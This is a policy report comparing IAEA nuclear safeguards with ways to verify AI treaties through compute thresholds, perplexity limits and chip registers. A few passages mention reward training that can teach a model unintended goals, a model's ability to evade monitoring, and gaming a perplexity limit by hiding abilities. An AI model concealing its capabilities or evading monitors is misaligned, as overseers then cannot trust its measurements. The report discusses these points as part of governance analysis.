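All this information changed how the agency plans its inspections. Its older Safeguards Criteria listed fixed checks for each type of facility, so similar reactors in two countries received similar treatment. Since 2004, it has called its broader approach the "State-level concept". The IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014) defines this as considering a state's nuclear activities and capabilities as a whole, within the limits of its safeguards agreement.

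The planning starts with acquisition path analysis, in which analysts work out how a particular state could get material for a weapon. A state with a fuel plant might take low-enriched uranium from the plant and enrich it further at a secret site. A state with its own enrichment plant might misuse that plant, and either state might build everything in secret. Analysts then estimate how long each route would take. Experts from 13 countries, including Russia and the US, helped define a model secret facility with standard times for processing one significant quantity, so that different analysts should get similar estimates.

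The IAEA calls a route "near term" if it would take two years or less, "medium term" if two to five, and "long term" if more than five. It sets higher detection goals for short routes and for routes that use plutonium, highly enriched uranium or the plants that make them. A team responsible for the state then sets targets for detecting each step and chooses inspections to meet them. For the fuel-plant route, it might schedule checks on the declared uranium while staff in Vienna look for signs of a secret enrichment plant.

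Six state-specific factors shape the plan:

- the type of safeguards agreement and the conclusion the agency has drawn about the state
- the state's fuel cycle and related technical abilities
- the technical abilities of its national or regional accounting system
- whether the agency can use certain measures there
- how, and how far, the state cooperates with the agency
- the agency's past experience in the state

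Russia and several other countries objected to this approach. Under fixed criteria, a government could see why it received as many visits as it did. Judging the state as a whole gives officials more discretion, and critics worried that politics or intelligence from rival governments would influence their decisions. Member states raised enough questions at a 2013 Board meeting that the agency held six technical meetings the next year.

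The Secretariat, the agency's staff, answered that it would use uniform procedures and treat all states with the same type of agreement consistently, and that the approach would create no new rights or obligations. In 2019, it began a project to make the analyses more consistent, which suggests the critics were partly right. By mid-2025, it had applied the revised method to 45 states. For almost all states, the expected number of visits stayed the same or fell.

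Standard times and detection goals partly answer the objection by limiting what an individual analyst can decide, but assessing a factor like cooperation still takes judgment. The plan for each state is also an internal document, so outsiders can't compare plans to check that the agency treated two states alike. As of 2025, the agency had not yet decided how to apply the revised method to states with voluntary-offer agreements, which include the US and China.

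### What the "broader conclusion" asserts

For a state with both a comprehensive agreement and an Additional Protocol, the agency can draw the "broader conclusion" that all nuclear material in the state remained in peaceful activities. To do so, it must find no sign that the state diverted declared material or misused declared plants, and no sign of undeclared material or activities anywhere in the country. Otherwise, it can conclude at most that the *declared* material remained in peaceful activities.

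In 2023, the IAEA drew the conclusion about all material for 74 states and the weaker one for 107. The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026) puts the first figure at 75 for 2025, with evaluations still under way for 63 other states that have both agreements. Nearly three decades after the Board approved the protocol, the agency draws the stronger conclusion for well under half the states it inspects.

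Even the stronger conclusion means only that the agency looked properly and found nothing. The IAEA says it can offer credible but never absolute assurance. War can also prevent the agency from drawing the conclusion, even when nobody suspects cheating. According to the European Union, the agency could not draw it for Ukraine in 2025 because inspectors could not verify some declared material, for reasons outside Ukraine's control.

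### The size and cost of the system

In the article *Viewpoint*, Madden, an IAEA safeguards evaluator, puts the number of states under safeguards in 2026 at 192. The agency's most recent published totals come from several different years.

| Item | Figure | Year |
|---|---|---|
| States under safeguards | 192 | 2026 |
| States with an Additional Protocol in force | 144 | mid-2025 |
| Surveillance cameras | nearly 1,400 | 2025 |
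| Instruments that measure nuclear material without destroying it | 1,056 | 2023 |
| Facilities sending data remotely | 165 | 2023 |
| Facilities and other locations under safeguards | 1,367 | 2023 |
| Safeguards staff | 848 | 2023 |
| Safeguards part of the regular budget | about €172 million | 2026, proposed |

The budget figure comes from the IAEA's *Scale of Assessment of Member States’ Contributions towards the Regular Budget* (2025), which adds euros and dollars at a one-to-one exchange rate. The figure is about 39 percent of the agency's proposed regular budget of €439 million. Some governments also give extra money for safeguards, totaling €28 million in 2023.

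In that year, the agency had about 236,000 significant quantities of material under safeguards and a regular safeguards budget of €162 million, or roughly €690 for each bomb's worth. Its staff spent 14,302 days in the field. If each of these is one person's working day, about 39 people were inspecting worldwide on an average day. Cameras, seals and remote sensors let so few people cover so many places, but the agency needs many more people at headquarters and in laboratories to interpret what comes back.

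### Twenty-four tools

Krawec lists 24 tools the IAEA uses to evaluate states and sorts them into three streams of information. The first is what states declare and report. The second is what the agency collects itself, mainly during inspections. The third is everything else, including open sources, the agency's databases and what governments say about one another. Analysts compare the streams, so a state that wants to hide something has to make its own reports agree with measurements and outside information it doesn't control.

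Krawec looks for an AI counterpart to each tool and works through three examples in detail.

| IAEA tool | Possible AI counterpart | Krawec's rating of feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| Open Source Information System | A public database of news, research papers, patents and shipping information about AI | High |
| Voluntary Reporting Scheme, through which states share more than they have to | Extra disclosures by developers, such as compute use or the results of safety tests | Medium |
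| Physical inventory listing, an itemized list of the material at a facility | A confidential list of all the hardware in a data center | Low |

The inventory list is the closest of the three to nuclear accounting, but Krawec rates it lowest because someone would need the power to demand it. Anyone with funding could start the database without asking a government or a company. The ratings cover how easy each tool would be to set up, not how likely it would be to catch a violation. A database of public information might pick up a rumor of an undeclared training run, but inspectors would still need something to check the rumor against.

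The claim that the IAEA relies on a few measurements is only half true, judging by the inventory and the history since 1991. The core of its system is narrow and quantitative, and inspectors can calculate how large a loss they might miss. To look for undeclared activity, however, the agency uses many kinds of sources and relies heavily on judgment, and no formula gives its chance of missing a secret plant.

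### From a discrepancy to the Security Council

When the agency finds an inconsistency, it first asks the state to explain it. It may then ask for access to a place, a document or a person. If the answers don't satisfy the agency, its 35-country Board of Governors can find that the state has broken its safeguards agreement. Under the agency's statute, the Board must report such a finding to the Security Council, which can impose sanctions.

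Iran has gone through most of this process twice. In 2002, an Iranian opposition group revealed two nuclear sites that Iran had not declared, including an enrichment plant under construction at Natanz. The Board reported the case to the Security Council in February 2006, after more than three years of investigation, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program*. The council passed six resolutions, and in 2015 Iran accepted strict limits and extra inspections in a deal with six powers. The US left the deal in 2018, and Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2021.

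In the second case, inspectors took samples in 2019 at Turquzabad, a warehouse site near Tehran, and found uranium particles that Iran's declarations didn't explain. In 2020, Iran blocked access to two other locations for months before letting inspectors in. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) concludes that Iran never gave a technically credible explanation for the undeclared material and activities at Turquzabad, Lavisan-Shian and Varamin. The agency judged that all three sites had belonged to an undeclared nuclear program that ran until the early 2000s.

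On 12 June 2025, the Board found Iran in non-compliance, six years after inspectors first took samples at Turquzabad. The agency aims to detect a loss of highly enriched uranium within one month, but there is no comparable deadline for deciding what a discrepancy means or for acting on it.

Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites the next day, and the US joined the attacks on 22 June. The agency withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and in July Iran passed a law suspending cooperation. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), Iran and the agency agreed on procedures for new inspections in September, but Iran ended that agreement in November. The US and Israel attacked Iran again in February 2026.

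In June 2026, the Board repeated its finding by 21 votes to 3, with 10 abstentions. Its resolution, also titled *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), postponed the decision on when to report to the Security Council and what the report would contain. The council's six old resolutions had already come back into force in September 2025, after Britain, France and Germany triggered a separate procedure in the 2015 deal.

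### What inspectors no longer know

Before the first attacks, the accounts of Iran's declared uranium were in fairly good order. The IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60 percent, and inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of it. At 60 percent enrichment, the full amount contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. Since the attacks, the agency has been unable to say how much of the uranium still exists or where it is.

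Inspectors also lost continuity of knowledge, because they could no longer check the seals and cameras that had kept their earlier measurements valid. Kelly (2026), in *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says*, reports that inspectors making a new visit would first aim to see whether the seals were intact and whether any material was missing. In June 2026, IAEA head Rafael Grossi said that an interim US-Iran accord required inspections. Two days earlier, an Iranian deputy foreign minister had said there were no plans to allow them.

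The agency still did not have this access by late November. Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, reports that the agency's only inspections in the previous quarter were at the undamaged Bushehr power plant. The US, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of stonewalling. Iran's ambassador to the agency replied that blaming Iran for the disruption confused the victim with the aggressor, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) by the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV.

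Iran has also declared a plant that inspectors have never seen. It told the agency about the new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025, and inspectors planned to visit the next day, when the bombing began. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) cites a confidential IAEA report from November that says the agency still doesn't know the plant's exact location or whether it contains nuclear material. An earlier declaration might have helped. Other states with significant nuclear activities must send design information as soon as they decide to build a plant, but Iran stopped following that rule in 2021.

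The agency's wider sources have not made up for the loss. Satellite images showed regular traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium, but they couldn't show what the vehicles carried. Broad collection can help inspectors decide where to go, but they still need access to measure what is there.

### Brundage on an "IAEA for AI"

During the bombing in June 2025, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage argued in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”* that Iran's case showed the limits of copying the IAEA for AI. He likes the idea of such an institution, and even thinks computing supply chains would be easier to monitor than nuclear ones because so few companies make advanced chips and the machines that produce them. But the IAEA had access and credibility, hardly anyone doubted its main findings about Iran, and war came anyway.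 An inspectorate can establish facts and still be unable to settle what governments should do when a state won't follow the rules.

Brundage also describes a "last mile" problem. Inspectors could measure Iran's large-scale enrichment, but they couldn't easily establish whether its leaders had decided to build a weapon, and the US and Israel apparently disagreed about this. AI inspectors might keep track of the ten largest data centers but struggle with the top hundred or thousand. They might also miss that a company had switched off an important safety feature because it was slowing down research.

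Time is another difficulty. The 2015 deal aimed to keep Iran about a year away from having enough material for a bomb, to leave time to negotiate if it broke the rules. Brundage thinks the most dangerous steps in AI might take months but could conceivably take hours or less, and says nobody knows yet.

Later events strengthen the first argument in one respect. In June 2025, governments mostly agreed on the facts and disagreed about what to do. The attacks and Iran's refusal of access then left them unable to establish many of the facts. But Brundage also finds it plausible that the crisis would not have happened if the 2015 deal had still been in place, so the case is weaker evidence against inspections combined with agreed limits than against inspections alone.

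It can still make sense to use a few measurements to detect a violation, but quick detection helps little if the response takes years. A company with 100,000 chips could finish the 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP training run calculated earlier in nine days. If a verifier discovered such a run halfway through, the parties would have less than a week to ask questions, arrange access and reach a finding, unless they had agreed in advance on a faster response, such as pausing the run while inspectors checked.

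## Setting the amount of compute that matters

Nuclear inspectors plan their work around a fixed amount of material, which for plutonium is 8 kg. To check a rule on AI training, a verifier would need a similar threshold for compute. Lawmakers have mostly chosen 10<sup>25</sup> or 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, while the bans in treaty proposals start at between 10<sup>24</sup> and 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP. None of these compute thresholds is a known point at which a model becomes dangerous.

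### Thresholds in law

The European Union's AI Act (2024) presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to train it. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing this threshold, or of learning that it will. It must also test the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft. A developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can designate models that used less compute, for example because they have many users.

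California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies to developers that train a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. The total includes compute for later changes to the model, so a developer can't stay below the threshold by counting only the first run. Developers above it must publish a report on each new frontier model they release and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) explains that because companies hold most of the expertise, the law lets them design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, while government bodies can check their claims.

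New York's RAISE Act also sets its threshold at 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. The governor signed it in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it close to California's law, though developers will have only 72 hours to report an incident. The act takes effect in January 2027. Illinois has since enacted its own law on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier*.

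The European, Californian and New York laws rely on developers to add up their own compute. None bans training above its threshold or provides for inspectors to count chips.

### Limits in treaty proposals

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight treaty proposals, four of which name a compute threshold. The lowest is in a draft agreement by Scher and colleagues (2025), which would ban training above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Al Ramiah and colleagues (2025) would set the limit at 10<sup>25</sup>. *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues, 2025) and *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) would allow up to 10<sup>27</sup>.

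| Proposal | Ban on training above | License or monitoring above | Limits on the speed of a cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, or 10<sup>23</sup> for post-training | 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP | Monitoring above 16 H100s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | None given | None given |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP | 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | License above 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s (100 H100s), ban above 10<sup>19</sup> (10,000) |
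| Aguirre | 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP | 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | License above 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP/s (1,000 H100s), ban above 10<sup>20</sup> (100,000) |

The highest compute threshold for a ban is a thousand times the lowest. By comparison, critics of the IAEA's plutonium figure wanted to cut it to about an eighth of its value.

### From operations to days

An inspector can't see a total number of operations, but can see chips and a calendar. The time a cluster needs to reach a threshold is

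t = C / (n × s × u),

where C is the threshold in FLOP, n the number of chips, s the rated speed of each and u the share of that speed it achieves in practice. For 10,000 H100s at 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s and 40 percent utilization, 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP takes

10<sup>26</sup> / (10,000 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.4) = 2.5 × 10<sup>7</sup> seconds ≈ 289 days.

| Threshold | 1,000 chips | 10,000 chips | 100,000 chips | 1 million chips |
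|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | 29 days | 3 days | 7 hours | 42 minutes |
| 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | 289 days | 29 days | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | 8 years | 289 days | 29 days | 3 days |
| 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP | 79 years | 8 years | 289 days | 29 days |

These times depend on the assumptions. At 50 percent utilization, 100,000 chips would reach 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in 23 days instead of 29. Number format matters more than utilization. An H100 runs about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so developers who can train in 8 bits could finish in about half the time. The gap is larger for Nvidia's newer Rubin chips, which are 4.4 times as fast in 8 bits as in 16, according to a comment by the AI forecaster Vladimir Nesov on a post by backslashN (2026) on the forum LessWrong. If a treaty counted operations but didn't specify the number format, the parties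 would end up disagreeing about what it allowed.

Limiting a cluster's speed controls how soon anyone could break a limit on total compute. The largest cluster that Aguirre would allow needs 289 days to reach the 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP ban, and the largest that Miotti and colleagues would allow needs about eight years. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, someone with 16 H100s, the most that would escape monitoring, could reach 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP in 18 days but would need about five years to reach 10<sup>24</sup>. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran created a similar delay by limiting centrifuges. A developer could shorten the delay for AI training by linking several permitted clusters over a network, which Koopmanschap and Barten expect to become easier as developers learn to train with less communication between chips.

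### How often a verifier would have to look

The closest equivalent in compute to the IAEA's conversion times is the length of the training run. A site with 10,000 chips would take most of a year to reach 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, so there would be several quarterly inspections during the run. A company with 100,000 chips could barely fit the run between two monthly inspections, and one with a million could finish it in about three days.

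Random visits are harder to plan around. If inspectors visit a 100,000-chip site at random, once a month on average, the chance that at least one visit falls during a 29-day run is 1 − e<sup>−29/30</sup>, or about 62 percent. Weekly visits would raise it to 98 percent. At a site with a million chips, even visits averaging one a day would miss the three-day run entirely about 6 percent of the time. Inspectors who did arrive during the run would still have to recognize it as training. For the largest sites, then, a verifier would need instruments that record continuously, or records it can trust afterwards.

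How soon a verifier must detect a training run depends on the rule. If developers only have to declare their large runs, a verifier can find an undeclared run months later and still establish a violation. A ban requires detection before training ends, because the developer can copy the model after that, whereas a state that has built one bomb still needs more plutonium for the next.

A developer may also start from a permitted model. If that model was trained on 9 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, it needs only another 10<sup>25</sup> to reach the Californian threshold, which takes three days on 100,000 chips. Nuclear inspectors have a similar problem with stocks of enriched uranium, because a state that has them has already done much of the work. A verifier would need to keep a running total of compute for each model rather than treat every run as new.

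### How much compute frontier models use now

Anthropic said in December 2026 that most of the Claude models it had released that year took no more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to train, and many took considerably less. BackslashN adds that the figure includes post-training, the further training a model gets after it has learned to predict text.

Outsiders can estimate a model's training compute without seeing any chips. Training takes about six operations for each parameter (one of the adjustable numbers in a model) and each token (a word or part of a word) of training text:

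C ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

Nesov had guessed that Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.x on about 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. After the announcement, Nesov revised this to about 450 billion active parameters and 60 tokens per active parameter, or 27 trillion tokens. The formula then gives 7 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, a quarter of the earlier guess. If someone who follows these models closely can be wrong by a factor of four, a verifier would not want to rely on outside estimates.

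Nesov thinks Anthropic's strongest models, Claude Mythos and Claude Fable, probably used more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, and suggests 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> for the first version of Fable. For a larger model whose training Anthropic has postponed to January 2027, Nesov guesses 1.5 × 10<sup>27</sup>, which would exceed even the most permissive treaty limit.

Taken at face value, Anthropic's statement means that most of its 2026 models fall below the California and New York thresholds but well above the limit proposed by Scher and colleagues. Anthropic would still have duties under SB 53 if any one of its models exceeded the threshold. BackslashN thinks the statement is bad news for treaties that depend on monitoring compute. Plan A, one such scheme, assumed that developers could safely publish their algorithms because inspectors would monitor every cluster big enough to exploit them. Nesov replies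 that the effect on such treaties depends on how much compute the more dangerous abilities need, and estimates that reproducing the first Fable with the best current methods would still take about 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP.

### Why the amount keeps changing

That estimate already allows for better algorithms, which Nesov thinks made a given amount of compute about three times as effective in 2026. Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that the compute needed to predict text equally well halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. At the central rate, a developer could match the results of a 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP run with 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP after about 27 months, or after 17 to 47 months over the full range. A threshold could therefore lose most of its meaning within a few years, while countries were still signing the treaty.

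Estimates of this kind leave out improvements made after the model has learned to predict text, such as those from reinforcement learning. In this stage, the model attempts tasks such as mathematics or programming, and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. The research group Epoch AI combines results from many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to its *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score rose almost twice as fast in the last two years as in the two before. The speedup roughly coincided with the growing use of reinforcement learning.

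This further training can be cheap. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported spending $294,000 to turn its V3 model into R1, one of the best reasoning models of early 2025, compared with about $5.6 million to train V3. By the formula above, V3 took about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and the extra training added around 5 percent, so R1 was well below the EU's threshold. Scher and colleagues try to address this by giving post-training its own, lower limit. Miotti and colleagues instead require a new license whenever a change makes a model more capable, however little compute the change took, but then someone has to test whether the model has improved.

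Developers can also improve a finished model's performance by using more compute at inference. Each token takes about two operations per parameter, so a model that reasons for 100,000 tokens before answering uses roughly a hundred times the compute of one that answers in 1,000. When the ARC Prize Foundation tested a preview of OpenAI's o3 on its reasoning puzzles in December 2024, raising the compute per task 172-fold increased the score from 75.7 to 87.5 percent. The gain was modest for so much extra compute, but a count of training compute would not reflect it. A buyer with enough chips could therefore get better performance from a model than its developer reported when training ended.

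Distillation may be the hardest of these to cover with a threshold. A developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a stronger one, and so gets the benefit of the large run without repeating it. Reinforcement learning brought one of DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter models to 47 percent on a mathematics competition, but training it on examples from the stronger R1 model instead brought it to 72.6 percent. Training a model of that size on ten billion tokens takes about 2 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP, which is one fifty-thousandth of California's threshold and which a hundred H100s could complete in about 13 hours.

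New York's legislature tried to address this problem in the version of the RAISE Act it passed in June 2025, which also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the compute for them cost more than $5 million. At $2 an hour for an H100, $5 million buys about 3.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. The example above used nearly 2,000 times less, so the clause would not have covered it. But a developer can distill only from a stronger model that already exists, so a threshold can still slow the first developer to reach a given ability, even if it does little to slow those that follow.

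The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb depends on how readily its nuclei split, how many neutrons they release and how densely the metal packs. A skilled designer can use less by compressing the metal harder, but the amount doesn't keep falling year after year. By contrast, if the compute needed for a given AI ability halves every eight months, it falls to an eighth in two years.

### Moving the threshold, or using it as a filter

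Governments could lower the compute threshold as algorithms improve. The AI Act lets the European Commission amend its threshold, and California's technology department must recommend each year, starting in 2027, whether to update the definitions in SB 53. A treaty could schedule cuts, though nobody knows the right rate far in advance. Each cut also brings more companies and smaller facilities under the rule. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that smaller hidden facilities are much harder to find.

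Heim and Koessler defended a more modest use in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They argued that compute is a good first filter because developers can estimate it before training, outsiders can check it, and it correlates with a model's abilities. A model above the threshold would get a closer look, and test results would determine what its developer had to do. The threshold therefore only has to pick out models worth examining, not mark the point at which they become dangerous.

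A filter meant to select the few most advanced models needs a threshold that rises as companies spend more on training, or it will select dozens of ordinary ones. A limit meant to prevent a particular danger needs a threshold that falls as algorithms improve, so no fixed number serves either purpose for long. Anthropic's statement suggests that 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP is already too high to select every model at the frontier, even though companies keep buying more chips. A filter also works badly for distilled models, whose developers may use far less compute than the threshold.

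### Measuring the model instead

In late 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist suggested a yardstick based on the model itself. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) proposed that developers compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and use it in shared safety standards. Pachocki wanted developers to agree on limits that they would not cross until they could understand and monitor AI behavior well enough. Eight days later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they want safeguards in place before each step up.

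To calculate perplexity, a tester gives the model text it hasn't seen and records the probability p that it assigned to each token that actually came next. Over n tokens, the average surprise, called the loss, is

L = −(1/n) × (ln p<sub>1</sub> + ln p<sub>2</sub> + … + ln p<sub>n</sub>),

and perplexity is e<sup>L</sup>. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing blindly among eight options. Lower is better. Testers take the measurement after pretraining, the first stage, in which the model learns to predict text.

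A limit on perplexity has a clear advantage over a limit on the number of operations because it accounts for better pretraining algorithms, which produce a lower perplexity with the same compute. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a staff member at METR, an organization that tests AI models, who says that much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently rather than using more of it.

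Comparing models from different companies is harder because the companies split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total surprise of 2,000. If one splits it into 1,000 tokens, its loss is 2.0 and its perplexity is about 7.4. If the other splits it into 1,250 tokens, its loss is 1.6 and its perplexity is about 5. Dividing the total surprise by the number of characters instead of tokens removes the difference. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could fairly easily prepare a shared set of test texts for every company.

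Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, raised a more serious objection, that a limit based on loss leaves out reinforcement learning. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's own loss figures and called loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But three OpenAI models, GPT-4o, o1 and o3, had roughly the same loss and scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on the combined capability measure Kaplan uses. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3 to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137. The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 explains in *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026) that a limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

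OpenAI's own curve supports the objection. Mowshowitz reads it as showing little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, even though GPT-5.2 came almost three years later and was far more capable. Pretraining then began improving quickly again with GPT-5.3. The curve may not be exact, since OpenAI acknowledges it had only a small amount of unseen text to test on.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tried to measure how much progress would continue under a limit. The study fitted the Epoch Capabilities Index scores of 19 downloadable reasoning models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, to perplexity and release date. Among models with equal perplexity, the score rose by 6.9 points a year. The best downloadable models overall improved by 13.3 points a year, so about 52 percent of the progress would have continued at a fixed perplexity, with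 a plausible range of 35 to 75 percent. Ivanov concludes that a limit could at most halve the speed of progress, if the result carries over to the leading companies' private models. It may not, because companies that could no longer improve pretraining would put more effort into everything else, and progress there might speed up or run out.

Kaplan expects developers facing a limit on perplexity to put their compute into reinforcement learning. He thinks this would be dangerous, because training by reward can teach a model to pursue something its developers didn't intend. 凤凰网科技 reports that Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks on which models practice, and evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. If Kaplan is right, a limit on perplexity could slow AI progress and make the remaining progress riskier.

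The remaining objection is that developers could easily cheat. A developer can't easily undo compute it has used, but it can make a model worse at predicting text without making it less capable. Larsen and colleagues, like Ivanov, give the example of a model that never writes the letter Z. Its perplexity would be infinite because it gives some correct tokens a probability of zero, yet it could still be extremely capable. An auditor would notice that trick, but detecting subtler ones might require reading the training code and data, or training the model a little further to bring out hidden abilities. Auditors also might not know what counts as cheating if a company switched to a training method that predicts several tokens at once.

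Larsen and colleagues support the proposal anyway, provided a reasonable third party judges compliance. They think developers could amend a flawed standard over time, and that slowing pretraining would help even if other progress continued. They worry more that companies would keep discovering better algorithms without using them. If someone then lifted or broke the limit, or stole the algorithms, progress could jump. They would therefore also restrict research on pretraining algorithms, though compliance with that restriction is much harder to check than a single measurement.

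Kaplan would keep perplexity as one of several measures, alongside what the finished model can do, how well it can evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic also plans to give outside evaluators the same kind of access as its own risk assessment staff, according to its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*.

Perplexity by itself is a targeted indicator, since one number on a fixed set of texts reveals little about a company's customers or staff. But a verifier needs much deeper access to make perplexity hard to fake than to count chips. The verifier can also test only the models it knows about, so a limit on perplexity would still depend on finding the chips that could train an undeclared model.

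## Counting the chips and where they are

A verifier can check any limit governments set only on the chips it knows about. A register of chips would be the closest AI equivalent to the IAEA's accounts of uranium and plutonium. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, compares nuclear material accountancy to a register that follows each chip from the factory to its destruction. Seven of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include a chip register.

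A verifier could track individual chips, search for secret data centers, or do both. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, would do some of each but rely more on tracking chips. They expect developers to get better at spreading one training run over many sites, which would make each site smaller and harder to find. Only a few companies make the chips, so a verifier could start tracking each chip at the factory.

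### From wafer to data center

An AI chip starts on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon. The Taiwanese company TSMC prints circuits on nearly all the most advanced wafers, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. Three other companies make high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that supply data fast enough to keep the circuits from sitting idle. TSMC then mounts the circuits and the memory side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring, a step called advanced packaging.

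Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) estimates how much of each component goes to Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, the four leading US designers of AI chips.

| Stage | Who does it | Share used by the four designers |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced wafers | Almost entirely TSMC | About 11 percent in 2024 and 2025 |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Nearly all in the second half of 2025 |
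| Advanced packaging | TSMC | 80–85 percent after TSMC expanded in 2025 |

Memory and packaging are much better places to count AI chips than wafers are. Nearly all memory and packaging goes into AI hardware, while most wafers become chips for phones, PCs and other equipment.

They also let a verifier check one company's figures against another's. Nvidia's B300 chip has 288 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory. If the memory makers report selling 288 million gigabytes for this chip, Nvidia should be able to account for about a million B300s, allowing for stocks and breakage. To hide a large batch, Nvidia and a memory maker would both have to falsify their books. Epoch AI already does a rough version of this calculation from public data, adjusting for the months between making a component and selling the finished chip.

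After packaging, the chips spread to many more places. Nvidia sells many of them through server manufacturers and distributors, who supply cloud companies, universities, government projects and other buyers. A verifier could post staff at every packaging plant, but not at every reseller.

Chips have reached the wrong buyer even from the narrow part of the supply chain. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the Chinese company Huawei allegedly obtained more than two million chips from TSMC through front companies. A count at the factory would still have been correct, because TSMC would have known how many chips it had made for these customers. A register therefore has to record who really owns each chip, which is harder to establish than the number of chips.

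China is also building its own chip supply chain. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, mainly because it can't get enough high-bandwidth memory. With only Chinese-made memory, Huawei's output could stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. Inspectors would still need access to Chinese factories as well as TSMC's, or the register would omit a source of chips that China intends to expand.

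### The chip balance

For any country, company or site, a verifier could write the same kind of balance that nuclear inspectors use:

chips unaccounted for = opening stock + production + imports − exports − verified scrapping − closing stock.

Suppose a country starts the year with 500,000 chips, makes none, imports 200,000 and exports 30,000. Inspectors watch its companies destroy 10,000 worn-out chips and then count 655,000 at the end of the year. The balance is

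500,000 + 0 + 200,000 − 30,000 − 10,000 − 655,000 = 5,000.

The scrapping has to be verified because an owner could otherwise report chips as destroyed and sell them.

At a large reprocessing plant, a gap of under 1 percent could easily be measurement error. But chips are whole objects with serial numbers, so two inspectors should get the same count, and the gap should be zero, as at a reactor with sealed fuel assemblies. The 5,000 chips are missing because a record is late, wrong or false. Some may have been on a ship on New Year's Eve or back at the manufacturer for repair. A distributor may have sold others without telling anyone.

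Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025. When Nvidia cataloged the company's equipment, it found servers and racks equivalent to about 86,000 chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that the missing 50,000 were worth about $1.7 billion and, because most were a newer, faster type, amounted to 111,000 H100-equivalents. These counts don't show where the missing chips went, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none were smuggled.

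### How much of the world's stock has a known owner

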